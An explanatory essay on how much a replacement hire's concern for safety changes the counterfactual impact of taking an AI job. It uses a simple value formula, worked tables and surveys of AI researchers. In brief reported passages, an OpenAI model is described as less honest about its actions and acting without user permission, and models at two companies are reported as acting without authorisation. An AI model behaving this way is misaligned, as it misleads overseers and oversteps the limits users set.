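# How the replacement hire's concern for safety changes the counterfactual impact of taking a job in AI

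## Counterfactual impact and the person who would get the job instead

The counterfactual impact of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened if they had not. Usually somebody else would have had the job, so the estimate of what would have happened is mostly a guess about how good that person would have been at the work, what they would have cared about, and which decisions they would have made differently. Here, the candidate is the person weighing the job, and the replacement hire is the person who would fill it if the candidate did not.

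Philosophers and careers advisers call this issue replaceability. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Its topic page on replaceability defines a person as more replaceable when the impact of their role would change less if the next most likely candidate held it.

The question comes up in artificial intelligence (AI) because some people choose jobs there to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. They look mainly at a few kinds of employer. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the nonprofit careers adviser 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in its August 2024 revision. Government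 AI testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models for dangerous abilities and report their findings to officials and to the companies. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring experts together to agree on written technical requirements, which companies can adopt and regulators can cite.

A safety role at an AI company is meant to make AI systems safer, for instance by researching how to keep a model acting as its users intend, or by protecting a model's files from theft. A capabilities role is meant to make the systems more powerful. 80,000 Hours estimates that the vast majority of jobs at these companies, whatever their titles, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress.

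### The surgeon and the charity worker

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the standard illustration in the organization's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. Someone becomes a surgeon and performs a hundred life-saving operations. If they had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have operated instead, and most of those patients would have lived anyway. The first surgeon's counterfactual impact is therefore fewer than a hundred lives saved, though the example doesn't specify a number.

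In a later interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd supposed for the sake of argument that the doctor's real contribution was ten lives rather than a hundred, and called the ratio, 10%, the replaceability factor. The factor is lower for more replaceable people, and zero for someone fully replaceable. Todd said the UK's roughly hundred thousand doctors already treat the patients in most need, so one more doctor does less good than the average doctor appears to do. This part of the reduction in medicine has little to do with who the replacement hire is.

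William MacAskill, a philosopher and the other co-founder of 80,000 Hours, illustrated the comparison with simple numbers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagined Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Such jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone else. If the charity selects well, that person would be a little less efficient and save perhaps nine, so Sophie's difference is one life a week. MacAskill added in a footnote that the real effects can be considerably more complex, but he did not think the complications affected the philosophical point.

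Both examples implicitly assume that the replacement has the same goal as the person who takes the job. The other surgeon wants the patient to live, and the charity's next choice wants to save lives, as Sophie does, but is slightly less good at it. Each comparison is therefore between two people who differ only a little in skill. The assumption is reasonable for surgery, because training, licensing and having the patient in front of them push all surgeons toward the same goal. An essay on the EA Forum, *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, states explicitly that the next-best candidate would probably have had similar values and skills. It limits its conclusions to work such as charity jobs and uncontroversial civil service posts in public health, and excludes fields like party politics, where the next-best candidate could hold very different values.

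The "slightly less good" half of the assumption has had more scrutiny than the "wants the same thing" half. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a spreadsheet model that draws imaginary applicants at random and compares the best with the second best. If ability follows a normal distribution, the gap between the top two shrinks as the number of applicants grows and settles at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people far outstrip the rest, the gap can widen as the pool grows, making the winner harder to replace. Rob Wiblin, who built the model, was highly unsure which distribution fits real jobs, and found that the gaps shrink when employers misjudge applicants. The model ranks people by productivity alone, so it treats two applicants with the same score as interchangeable even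 if they would do different things in the job.

### A release-testing lead who treats the tests as a formality

Suppose a frontier AI company needs someone to lead release testing, the checks that staff run on a new model before customers can use it. The candidate and the replacement hire are equally able, and either would run every test on schedule and write a clear report. Then a model scores just inside the range that the company's policy treats as dangerous. The candidate would take the score as evidence, ask for more tests and recommend holding the release. The replacement hire, who regards the tests as a formality, would dismiss the score as noise, rerun the test under settings that make a dangerous score less likely until the model passes, and approve the release.

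A manager who compared the two on output would see no difference, and the candidate would score zero on a scale like Sophie's. But if the model is dangerous, whether the public is exposed to it may depend on whether the candidate has the job. The two figures in the subtraction need not be as close as ten and nine were. The replacement hire's figure could even be negative, if his signature reassures colleagues about a danger they would otherwise have investigated.

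The case is favourable to the candidate, since the two leads would agree about most releases. Where the model is harmless, the candidate's extra caution causes some delay and gains nothing. The executives might also overrule a recommendation to wait, in which case the choice of lead would hardly affect what happened.

Real release decisions leave room for this kind of difference. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks unaided, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with work without asking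 the user's permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily. Someone had to set the standard for release and judge whether a model that was better in some respects and worse in others met it. The episode doesn't prove that a different person in Jain's post would have released the model, since the problems may have been obvious enough that anyone would have stopped it.

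### Competence, safety motivation, judgment and discretion

Describing the two release-testing leads requires more than one measure of how good a person is at a job. Competence is how much of the job's work a person gets done, whatever direction that work takes. The two leads are equally competent. Safety motivation is how much a wish to reduce catastrophic risk guides a person's choices at work. The motivation gap is the difference in safety motivation between the candidate and the replacement hire. Judgment is how well a person can tell which actions in the job reduce that risk. A lead who cares a great deal but can't tell a meaningful test result from an accident of the settings has poor judgment.

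Discretion, a property of the job rather than the person, is the part of the job's effect that depends on choices left to its holder. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post about investment banking, describes this idea without using the word. It argues that if many bankers have no particular ethical motivation, someone who enters banking with ethical concerns probably cares more than the person who would otherwise have the job, and so is more likely to make the ethical choice whenever a choice is fairly free. It adds that where no choice is free, being the banker does no harm anyway. That last step is too hasty, because a banker with no free choices can still be faster or more skilled than the replacement hire, and if the business is harmful, more of it gets done. The post later acknowledges that being better at the job could be good or bad.

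A person can be strong in one of competence, safety motivation and judgment but weak in another, because the three have different sources. Competence comes from aptitude and practice, and employers spend most of the hiring process trying to measure it. Safety motivation depends on what a person cares about, which coding tests don't measure. Judgment requires knowing how AI systems go wrong and being right fairly often about questions on which experts disagree. So a company may hire a superb engineer who never thinks about catastrophe, or one who cares deeply about safety but spends a year on a safety test that measures nothing useful. It may also hire someone who finds talk of catastrophe overblown but refuses, out of professional pride, to sign off on a result she doesn't believe. She might do as well as the candidate in the release-testing post.

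Safety motivation and good judgment are probably not independent. In the 2020 interview, Todd said that well-funded companies could not simply buy more AI safety researchers because research is hard to do well without caring about its goal, and money cannot quickly make people care. On this view, someone who badly wants to find out what would make AI safe will pick more useful topics than someone who finds the area intellectually interesting. If he is right, safety motivation improves judgment, at least in research, where choosing the topic is a large part of the job. But Todd was reporting a general sense among people in the field, and he cited no measurements.

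Greater competence helps only if the work itself is beneficial, a condition that is easy to miss in the examples of the surgeon and Sophie. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer from a frontier AI company is some reason to think the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, which is bad news if the work is harmful. High competence can cause a similar problem in a candidate with strong safety motivation but poor judgment, because it lets them carry out more of their mistakes.

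### How the idea of replaceability developed

The founders of 80,000 Hours developed the argument at the start of the 2010s and first used it to defend earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. *Against common sense* (MacAskill, 2011) listed the replaceability of workers among four reasons for choosing it over charity work. A charity would fill a worker's post with someone much like her, whereas the person who took her place in a lucrative firm would keep nearly all the money. The comparison already depended on a difference in values between the worker and her replacement, but that difference showed in how they used their pay. MacAskill's 2013 paper added differences in conduct on the job, as part of his case for morally controversial careers.

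In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) started with the Simple Analysis, in which the consequences of taking a job are the difference between what the candidate would do in it and what the replacement hire would do. He then raised an objection, the Iteration Effect. If the candidate takes the job, the replacement hire takes another one and displaces a third person, who displaces a fourth. His Sophisticated Analysis counts the effect of each step in that chain. Todd also defended the view that job-related consequences typically determine which career is ethically preferable, against objections based on moral constraints and on the harmful signals that a job choice might send.

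MacAskill's paper appeared in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, online in June 2013 and in print in 2014. By then the founders had begun to qualify the idea. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) reports that MacAskill distinguishes "simplistic" replaceability from a "correct" version, which includes the outcomes in every other job the decision affects.

In July 2015, Todd announced that 80,000 Hours no longer gave the idea as much weight. Some readers had misused it to dismiss the harm done by a job in, say, finance, because someone else would do it, and others to dismiss the good they could do at an effective charity. Todd replied that the argument shows only that true impact is smaller than it looks, and that half of a large benefit or harm is still large. It is hard to know how much smaller, because the employer may find nobody else at the salary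 and leave the post empty, the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and the person displaced may do something else valuable. He advised people to ask the employer what it would do without them, or to focus on things they could assess more confidently, such as the value of the organisation's work and their own fit for the post. He also apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple picture in its early days, which he feared had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

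Todd held to this view in the 2020 interview. He said replaceability might cut a person's impact by half, but other uncertainties about a career are so much larger that the correction rarely deserves much attention. He also noted that the benefit of freeing up the displaced person disappears if that person does not care about doing good. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on the EA Forum, extends this point to the rest of Todd's chain of displacements. Each person further down is less likely to share the candidate's priorities, so the good they do counts for less by the candidate's standards. The figure of one half came from supposing that the top candidate would have twice the impact of the next one. This assumes that both would work toward the same goal, so it gives no guidance about a replacement hire who would sign off regardless of the test results.

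## Adding values to the calculation

The two release-testing leads did the same amount of work, yet one of them would have exposed the public to a greater risk. We can use a small model to compare a difference of that kind with a difference in skill. The numbers in the model are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary amounts of risk reduction.

### A formula for one person in one job

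Let V be the value of having a particular person in a job:

V = c(b + d·m)

Here c is competence, and b is the value of the work the job requires of anyone who holds it. For the release-testing lead, b covers running the scheduled tests and writing them up. Discretion, d, is the value at stake in choices left to the holder, such as whether to treat a borderline score as a warning.

Safety motivation, m, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, a person uses every free choice to reduce catastrophic risk. At 0, they are indifferent, and their choices don't systematically raise or lower the risk. At −1, every free choice raises it. A person can have a negative m without malice. The lead who reruns a test until the model passes may only want to get the product out, but his choices still raise the risk.

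Competence multiplies everything inside the brackets, including any harm.

With the candidate as person 1 and the replacement hire as person 2, the difference between them is

V₁ − V₂ = c₁(b + d·m₁) − c₂(b + d·m₂)

To separate skill from values, imagine someone with the candidate's competence and the replacement's motivation, who would be worth c₁(b + d·m₂). Subtracting that quantity and adding it back gives

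V₁ − V₂ = (b + d·m₂)(c₁ − c₂) + d·c₁(m₁ − m₂)

The left-hand part is the competence term, the value of the extra work the candidate gets done if both people make the replacement's choices. The right-hand part is the motivation term, the motivation gap multiplied by the job's discretion and the candidate's competence. If the two people care equally, the motivation term is zero and the calculation is the one MacAskill made for Sophie. The motivation term is also zero if the job has no discretion, however much the two people differ in what they care about.

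The exact split is partly a convention. Changing motivation before competence would move a small amount from one term to the other without changing the total.

### A safety role with a lot of discretion

Suppose b is 10 and d is 20, so the job holder's choices can matter more than the dictated work. The candidate, with a competence of 1 and a safety motivation of 0.8, is worth 10 + 16 = 26. The table compares the candidate with three possible replacements, each with a competence of 0.95.

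| Replacement hire | m₂ | Replacement's value | Candidate's advantage | Competence term | Motivation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares almost as much | 0.7 | 22.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 16.0 |
| Cuts corners | −0.6 | −1.9 | 27.9 | −0.1 | 28.0 |

The candidate adds 3.2 if the replacement cares almost as much about safety. That is about 12% of what the candidate appears to achieve, close to Sophie's one life in ten. If the replacement is indifferent to safety, the candidate adds 16.5, nearly all of it because of the difference in motivation. An indifferent person would have to be 2.6 times as able as the candidate to do as much good in the job.

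The candidate's advantage over the corner-cutter, 27.9, is larger than the candidate's whole output of 26, because the candidate also prevents the harm the corner-cutter would have done. The replaceability factor from Todd's interview with Koehler and colleagues would be 107%. Todd's examples could not give a figure above 100%, because they assumed that the replacement would do some good.

The corner-cutter's value per unit of work is slightly negative, so hiring a more skilled version of him does more damage. The candidate's small lead in skill therefore counts for −0.1.

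Changing the job can matter as much as changing the replacement. Suppose b is 28 and d is 2, as they might be for someone who runs a fixed set of tests from a written protocol. The candidate now achieves 29.6, more than before, but the advantage over an indifferent replacement falls to 3.0. A candidate who compared the two jobs only by how useful the work was would therefore choose the one where taking the post makes less difference.

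A well-motivated candidate can also make things worse. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside to perform CPR and saves the patient, but causes permanent spinal damage that the paramedics would have avoided. In the model, a candidate with the same motivation of 0.8 but a competence of only 0.8 is worth 20.8 in the high-discretion job, which is 2 less than the replacement who cares almost as much but 11.3 more than the indifferent one. So whether to stand aside for someone more skilled depends on what that person would do in the job.

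### When the dictated work may itself be harmful

Whether a safety role has a positive b is disputed. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a company can use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets for improving its products. It adds that interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, could inspire more efficient algorithms. If the post is right about a particular job, b could be negative even for a job with "safety" in its title.

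Suppose b is −10 rather than 10 in the high-discretion job. The candidate's value drops from 26 to 6 and the indifferent replacement's from 9.5 to −9.5, but the gap between them shrinks slightly, from 16.5 to 15.5. The dictated work affects the comparison only through the difference in competence, which is small here. So if someone is certain to fill the job, two people who disagree about whether a team's work helps could still agree about which of two applicants should have it.

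A capabilities role might have b at −10 and d at 5, because the dictated work makes AI systems more powerful and the holder has a little room to make it safer. The candidate does harm, at −10 + 4 = −6, but an indifferent replacement with a competence of 0.95 does more harm, at −9.5. The candidate's advantage is 3.5, which is 4.0 for motivation less 0.5 for being better at harmful work. Caring more would not make the job beneficial, since even a motivation of 1 leaves the candidate at −5.

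This advantage disappears when the candidate's competence reaches about 1.6, because the harm from the extra work then cancels out the benefit of the better choices. A gap of that size is quite possible. If competence differed by the factor of two that Todd supposed for impact, the candidate would be worth −11.4 and do more harm than the replacement. It is a separate moral question whether doing less harm than someone else would justify taking a harmful job at all.

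### Not knowing who the next hire would be

A candidate rarely knows who came second. The usual treatment of this kind of uncertainty is to give each type of replacement a probability and average the results. Suppose the candidate for the high-discretion safety role thinks there is a 30% chance that the replacement cares almost as much, a 50% chance that he is indifferent and a 20% chance that he cuts corners. The expected advantage is

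0.3 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 16.5 + 0.2 × 27.9 = 14.8

The corner-cutter has a one in five chance of getting the job but accounts for more than a third of the total. Changing the probabilities to 80%, 15% and 5%, which might suit a team that recruits mainly from people worried about catastrophic risk, reduces the expected advantage to 6.4. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about the replacement's values. Whether his competence is 0.95 or 0.9 matters much less, changing the figure for an indifferent replacement by only half a unit.

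If all the possible replacements are equally able, the candidate can use their average motivation and get the same answer. The shortcut fails if skill and motivation go together, as Todd thought they did in safety research. Suppose the replacement is equally likely to be a caring person (0.7) with a competence of 1.1 or an indifferent one with a competence of 0.8. Using the averages gives a replacement worth 16.2, but the true expectation is 17.2 because the more skilled person also makes the better choices, so the candidate's advantage is smaller than the averages imply.

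The calculation should also include the possibility that no one else would be hired. Koehler and colleagues recorded Todd's argument that more applicants push salaries down slightly, which leads employers to hire slightly more, so each extra willing worker adds between zero and one person to the number employed. He guessed 0.5 on average, which Koehler called suspiciously convenient.

Todd expected the figure to vary a lot between fields. He took the number of barristers in the UK to be fixed, so each new barrister takes a place from someone else. At the other extreme, a fast-growing organisation may hire everyone above a certain standard, limited only by how many people its managers can absorb. It could do this for several years, about as long as many people stay in a job, and during that time each hire adds to the total number of staff.

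The model gives an empty post a value of zero. In the safety role, the chance of a vacancy raises the candidate's counterfactual impact, because the comparison is then with zero instead of the replacement's 9.5. In the capabilities role, a candidate who fills a post that would otherwise stay empty adds 6 units of harm and prevents none. Taking that job reduces harm on average only if the chance of a vacancy is below about 37%, so someone else has to be quite likely to do the work before the comparison with a careless replacement helps the candidate's case. If Todd's guess of 0.5 means an even chance that nobody else would do the work, taking the job does 1.25 units of net harm on average.

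### What both people would do instead

So far the calculation covers a single post. But counterfactual impact includes everything that happens because the candidate takes the job, and two people's careers change when that happens. The candidate gives up other work, and the person who would have had the post goes elsewhere. Let A be the good the candidate would have done elsewhere, and R the good the displaced person now does elsewhere. Each already allows for whoever would otherwise have done that other work. Then

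counterfactual impact = (V₁ − V₂) + R − A

A is the candidate's opportunity cost, and it still counts when the candidate cares much more about safety than the replacement does. Suppose the candidate could do safety research worth 12 at a nonprofit. If the replacement is indifferent to safety and would do nothing relevant elsewhere, taking the release-testing post adds 16.5 − 12 = 4.5. If the research were worth 18, taking the post would lose 1.5, so the candidate should leave it to the indifferent replacement.

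80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, a 2016 article since replaced by a longer one, describes a case in which the opportunity cost fell on other organisations. 80,000 Hours hired Rob Wiblin as a researcher after several other people had declined to join because they worried that they would be replaceable. Wiblin was probably better than the people it would otherwise have hired. But he left his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a colleague moved half his time from the Global Priorities Project to the Centre, and the Project had to spend time looking for an executive director. Comparing Wiblin only with the runner-up would have left out the disruption these two handovers caused.

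Todd noted that the value of R depends on what the displaced person cares about. *The value of coordination* presents a hypothetical in which Amy and Bob compete for a job that Amy would do slightly better. If she takes it, Bob goes to another valuable job in the same community, so her impact is larger than the small difference in skill suggests.

A replacement who cares about safety reduces the candidate's impact much less than the single-post comparison implies, provided that the replacement can do useful work elsewhere. In the model, the candidate's advantage over the replacement who cares almost as much was 3.2. Subtracting the candidate's own forgone research gives −8.8, which on its own would be a clear reason to decline the job. If the displaced person then does safety work worth 12 elsewhere, the total returns to 3.2, only a little below the 4.5 the candidate would add by displacing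 someone indifferent.

Rearranging the formula shows why 80,000 Hours told people to think about comparative advantage within their community. Taking the job has a positive effect when V₁ − A is greater than V₂ − R, that is, when the job improves on the candidate's alternative by more than it would improve on the rival's. If two people are equally motivated but the less able one has few good alternatives, the more able one may do more good by letting the other take the job.

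R could reasonably be below 12, even for a runner-up who cares about safety. Koehler asked Todd to imagine a world with only a hundred opportunities to do great work. Whoever took the last one would free up nobody, because the person they displaced would have nowhere to go. Todd agreed, but said that almost anyone could still take an ordinary job and donate part of the salary. For safety work, R therefore depends on how many other employers want the runner-up.

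A displaced person might also leave the field. Drescher (2020), in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts, wrote in May 2026 that she had almost always avoided applying for jobs in effective altruism over the previous twelve years, partly because she feared displacing a better candidate who would then drift into mainstream work, at worst building AI capabilities. She now thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that someone would be a better candidate than her and also lose their commitment more easily. She had also heard from hiring managers that some applicants lie about their qualifications, so staying out of a hiring round also risks leaving the job to someone worse.

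Drescher's correction seems reasonable where commitment is part of what makes someone the better candidate. It is weaker where an employer ranks people mostly on technical skill, since a rejected engineer with no strong motivation can easily take the next technical job. Her account is also one person's reasoning about her own choices, so it provides no evidence about what rejected applicants do.

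Todd has suggested that a candidate can probably often ignore displacement when the replacement does not share their values. This holds in the model's simplest case. If someone indifferent to safety loses the safety post and goes to work on accounting software, R is zero by the candidate's standards, and the figure of 16.5 needs no correction.

Indifferent people sometimes go to harmful jobs, though. Someone qualified to lead release testing at a frontier AI company is probably also qualified for a capabilities role there or at a competitor. If the indifferent person takes a capabilities role worth −9.5 that nobody else would have filled, the candidate's advantage falls from 16.5 to 7. If someone equally able and indifferent would have filled that role anyway, and now leaves the industry instead, the advantage stays at 16.5. An indifferent person's next job therefore matters when it is harmful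 and he adds to the number of people doing it.

The rule works less well for the corner-cutter. Suppose that, after losing the post, he takes an identical one at a rival company that would otherwise have gone to an indifferent person. The rival's release testing goes from 9.5 to −1.9, so R is −11.4. The candidate's advantage drops from 27.9 to 16.5, the same as for an indifferent replacement, because the corner-cutter has only changed employers and the indifferent person is the one who ends up outside the field. This is the Iteration Effect from Todd's thesis, and a difference in values can make it larger.

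So Todd's suggestion is most reliable when the runner-up's next job has little to do with catastrophic risk. His "probably" and "often" allow for exceptions, which may be fairly common in AI because the same technical skills qualify people for jobs that reduce the risk and jobs that increase it. The candidate would do better to ask where the runner-up is likely to work next than to assume that an uncaring runner-up has no further effect.

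### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is that m stands for both safety motivation and judgment. Someone with a motivation of 0.8 but poor judgment may make choices worth less than 0.8. The model also keeps m fixed for as long as the person has the job, although people's priorities can change at work.

Setting indifference at zero is also questionable. An indifferent person in a company under pressure to release products may go along with that pressure and so raise the risk without meaning to. Giving him a motivation of −0.2 instead of 0 raises the candidate's advantage in the high-discretion job from 16.5 to 20.3. In an office where careful checking is the norm, the same readiness to go along would reduce the candidate's advantage.

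Value may not rise smoothly with competence, although the formula treats it as if it does. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* compares a fundraiser who brings in $1 million with a runner-up who would have raised $800,000. It then describes a case in which a single donor gives $1 million to the better fundraiser but would have given the runner-up nothing. Similarly, if a slightly clearer safety case is what persuades a company's executives to delay a dangerous release, a small gap in competence is worth far more than the formula implies.

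The same essay gives a reason to think that discretion depends partly on who holds the job. In its example, a civil servant planning for pandemics might persuade the team to cover laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks. The colleagues might all agree with the idea without having thought of it themselves. A commenter on the essay added that experienced officials can often make the case for new work and then do it. Such people increase d when they take the post, so a comparison that gives both applicants the same d would underrate them.

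Finally, two people's counterfactual impacts don't necessarily add up to what they achieve together. *Counterfactual credit assignment* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who can each press a red or a green button to save chickens. Each press of green saves two chickens, while red saves three in total, but only if both press it. If each expects the other to press red, each counts red as worth three and green as worth two. So they both press red and save three chickens, when they would have saved four if both had pressed green.

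The same thing can happen to two safety-minded people deciding where to work. If a company will delay a release only if its testing lead and security lead both object, each can correctly claim the whole benefit of the delay, so adding their claims counts it twice. If each takes the job because they expect the other to be there, they may both pass up jobs elsewhere in which they would have done more good in total.

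## How likely the next candidate is to care about catastrophic risk

In the release-testing example, the candidate's advantage ranged from 3.2 to 27.9 depending on what the replacement hire cared about. A candidate usually has to estimate what the replacement would care about indirectly. One way is to start from a base rate, the share of people in the field who take catastrophic risk seriously. The candidate can then adjust it for the sort of person who wants this kind of job and for anything they can learn about the vacancy.

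### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures on AI researchers' concern about catastrophic risk come from the research group AI Impacts. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it published the results of the last one in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading machine learning venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least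 25%.

The answers varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one. So a replacement hire drawn at random from these researchers has about a one in four chance of putting the risk at 1% or less.

Concern rose between the last two rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for the same question as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. Many of the people who worry about extreme outcomes are also optimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance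 to extremely bad outcomes.

The share of researchers who count as concerned depends heavily on the question. About half put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. When AI Impacts asked how much various scenarios for the next thirty years worried them, 46% expressed substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for AI making false information easier to spread. Portfolio also mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. These results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else. But the open question is arguably a better guide to how someone would act in a job, where nobody prompts them to think about extinction before each decision.

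Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When asked in 2024 which pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. With so few respondents, the difference between 34% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

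None of these samples matches the people who apply to frontier AI companies. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents researchers at those companies, because they now publish less in the venues it sampled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. There is some evidence that frontier researchers worry more than academics, at least about fast progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish a base rate,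 but they suggest the larger survey could understate concern inside the companies.

The surveys are even less informative about people who don't publish research. A replacement hire for a job in product management or government relations may never have written a machine learning paper.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is a more direct source on company employees. Staff at frontier AI companies published this open letter on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatories a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

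thezvi also reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because its headcount seems to cover only DeepMind while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy made the same day, lists signatories from Google's cloud business, for example, as well as 62 from Meta. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously absent and that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior staff, so a typical employee was less likely to have signed than a well-known one.

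The ranking fits an account by Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote in a letter that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well but were locked in a race. If he is right, a replacement hire at Anthropic is more likely to worry about catastrophic risk than one in a similar post at OpenAI. But the letter is one person's description of his former colleagues, and it provides little evidence of how large the difference is.

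Signing the letter carried very little risk for most people. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company who signed were therefore backing a letter their employer had endorsed. Anyone still uneasy could sign anonymously, as 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list did.

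The letter's wording also let people with very different views agree. As The Decoder pointed out, signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. thezvi, who supports the letter, praised its deliberate vagueness about the dangers because people could sign without accepting any particular view of them. In the signatories' comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race toward an intelligence explosion and said that survival required coordination to slow it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed risks to safety, jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, and called for binding regulation. Although all four signed the letter, they might make quite different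 choices in the release-testing post.

A missing signature is also weak evidence. Trask counted on the first day, when some employees may not have seen the letter. Others may have objected to government involvement, or thought the text was too mild to be worth signing. So the table doesn't show that 90% of Anthropic's staff are indifferent to catastrophic risk.

### From stated concern to conduct at work

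Two people who are similarly worried about disaster can do opposite kinds of work. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Coxon also thought that AI could kill everyone, and both men signed the letter. But Coxon worked in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which mainly makes the model more powerful. If his employer replaced him with someone equally worried, the new hire would still be making models more powerful.

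In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Time reported. Their companies went on building more capable models. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training to investigate incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

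These people may be sincere. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may push for speed because they believe it would be higher if a rival got ahead. Someone else with the same estimate may think their own job doesn't affect the risk. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His remark appears in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which covers interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former staff of frontier AI companies. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that members of safety teams were over-represented, so the interviews don't show how many of their colleagues would say the same.

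In the model, m describes how people use their free choices, and a stated probability of disaster is only one influence on those choices, if it influences them at all. A tester who gives a 1% chance of disaster but can't stand sloppy work may hold back a model that a more worried colleague, under pressure to meet a deadline, would approve. Survey results therefore set only loose limits on the base rate. In the release-testing example, the replacement had a 30% chance of caring almost as much as the candidate. That is probably too high for a job filled from the general population of AI researchers, because caring in this sense means consistently acting on the concern, not only expressing it.

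### Who takes which job

People choose where to apply and employers choose among them, so a base rate alone isn't enough to estimate how likely the next candidate is to care about catastrophic risk. There seem to be no experiments on this selection in AI companies. Economists have studied it elsewhere, with mixed results.

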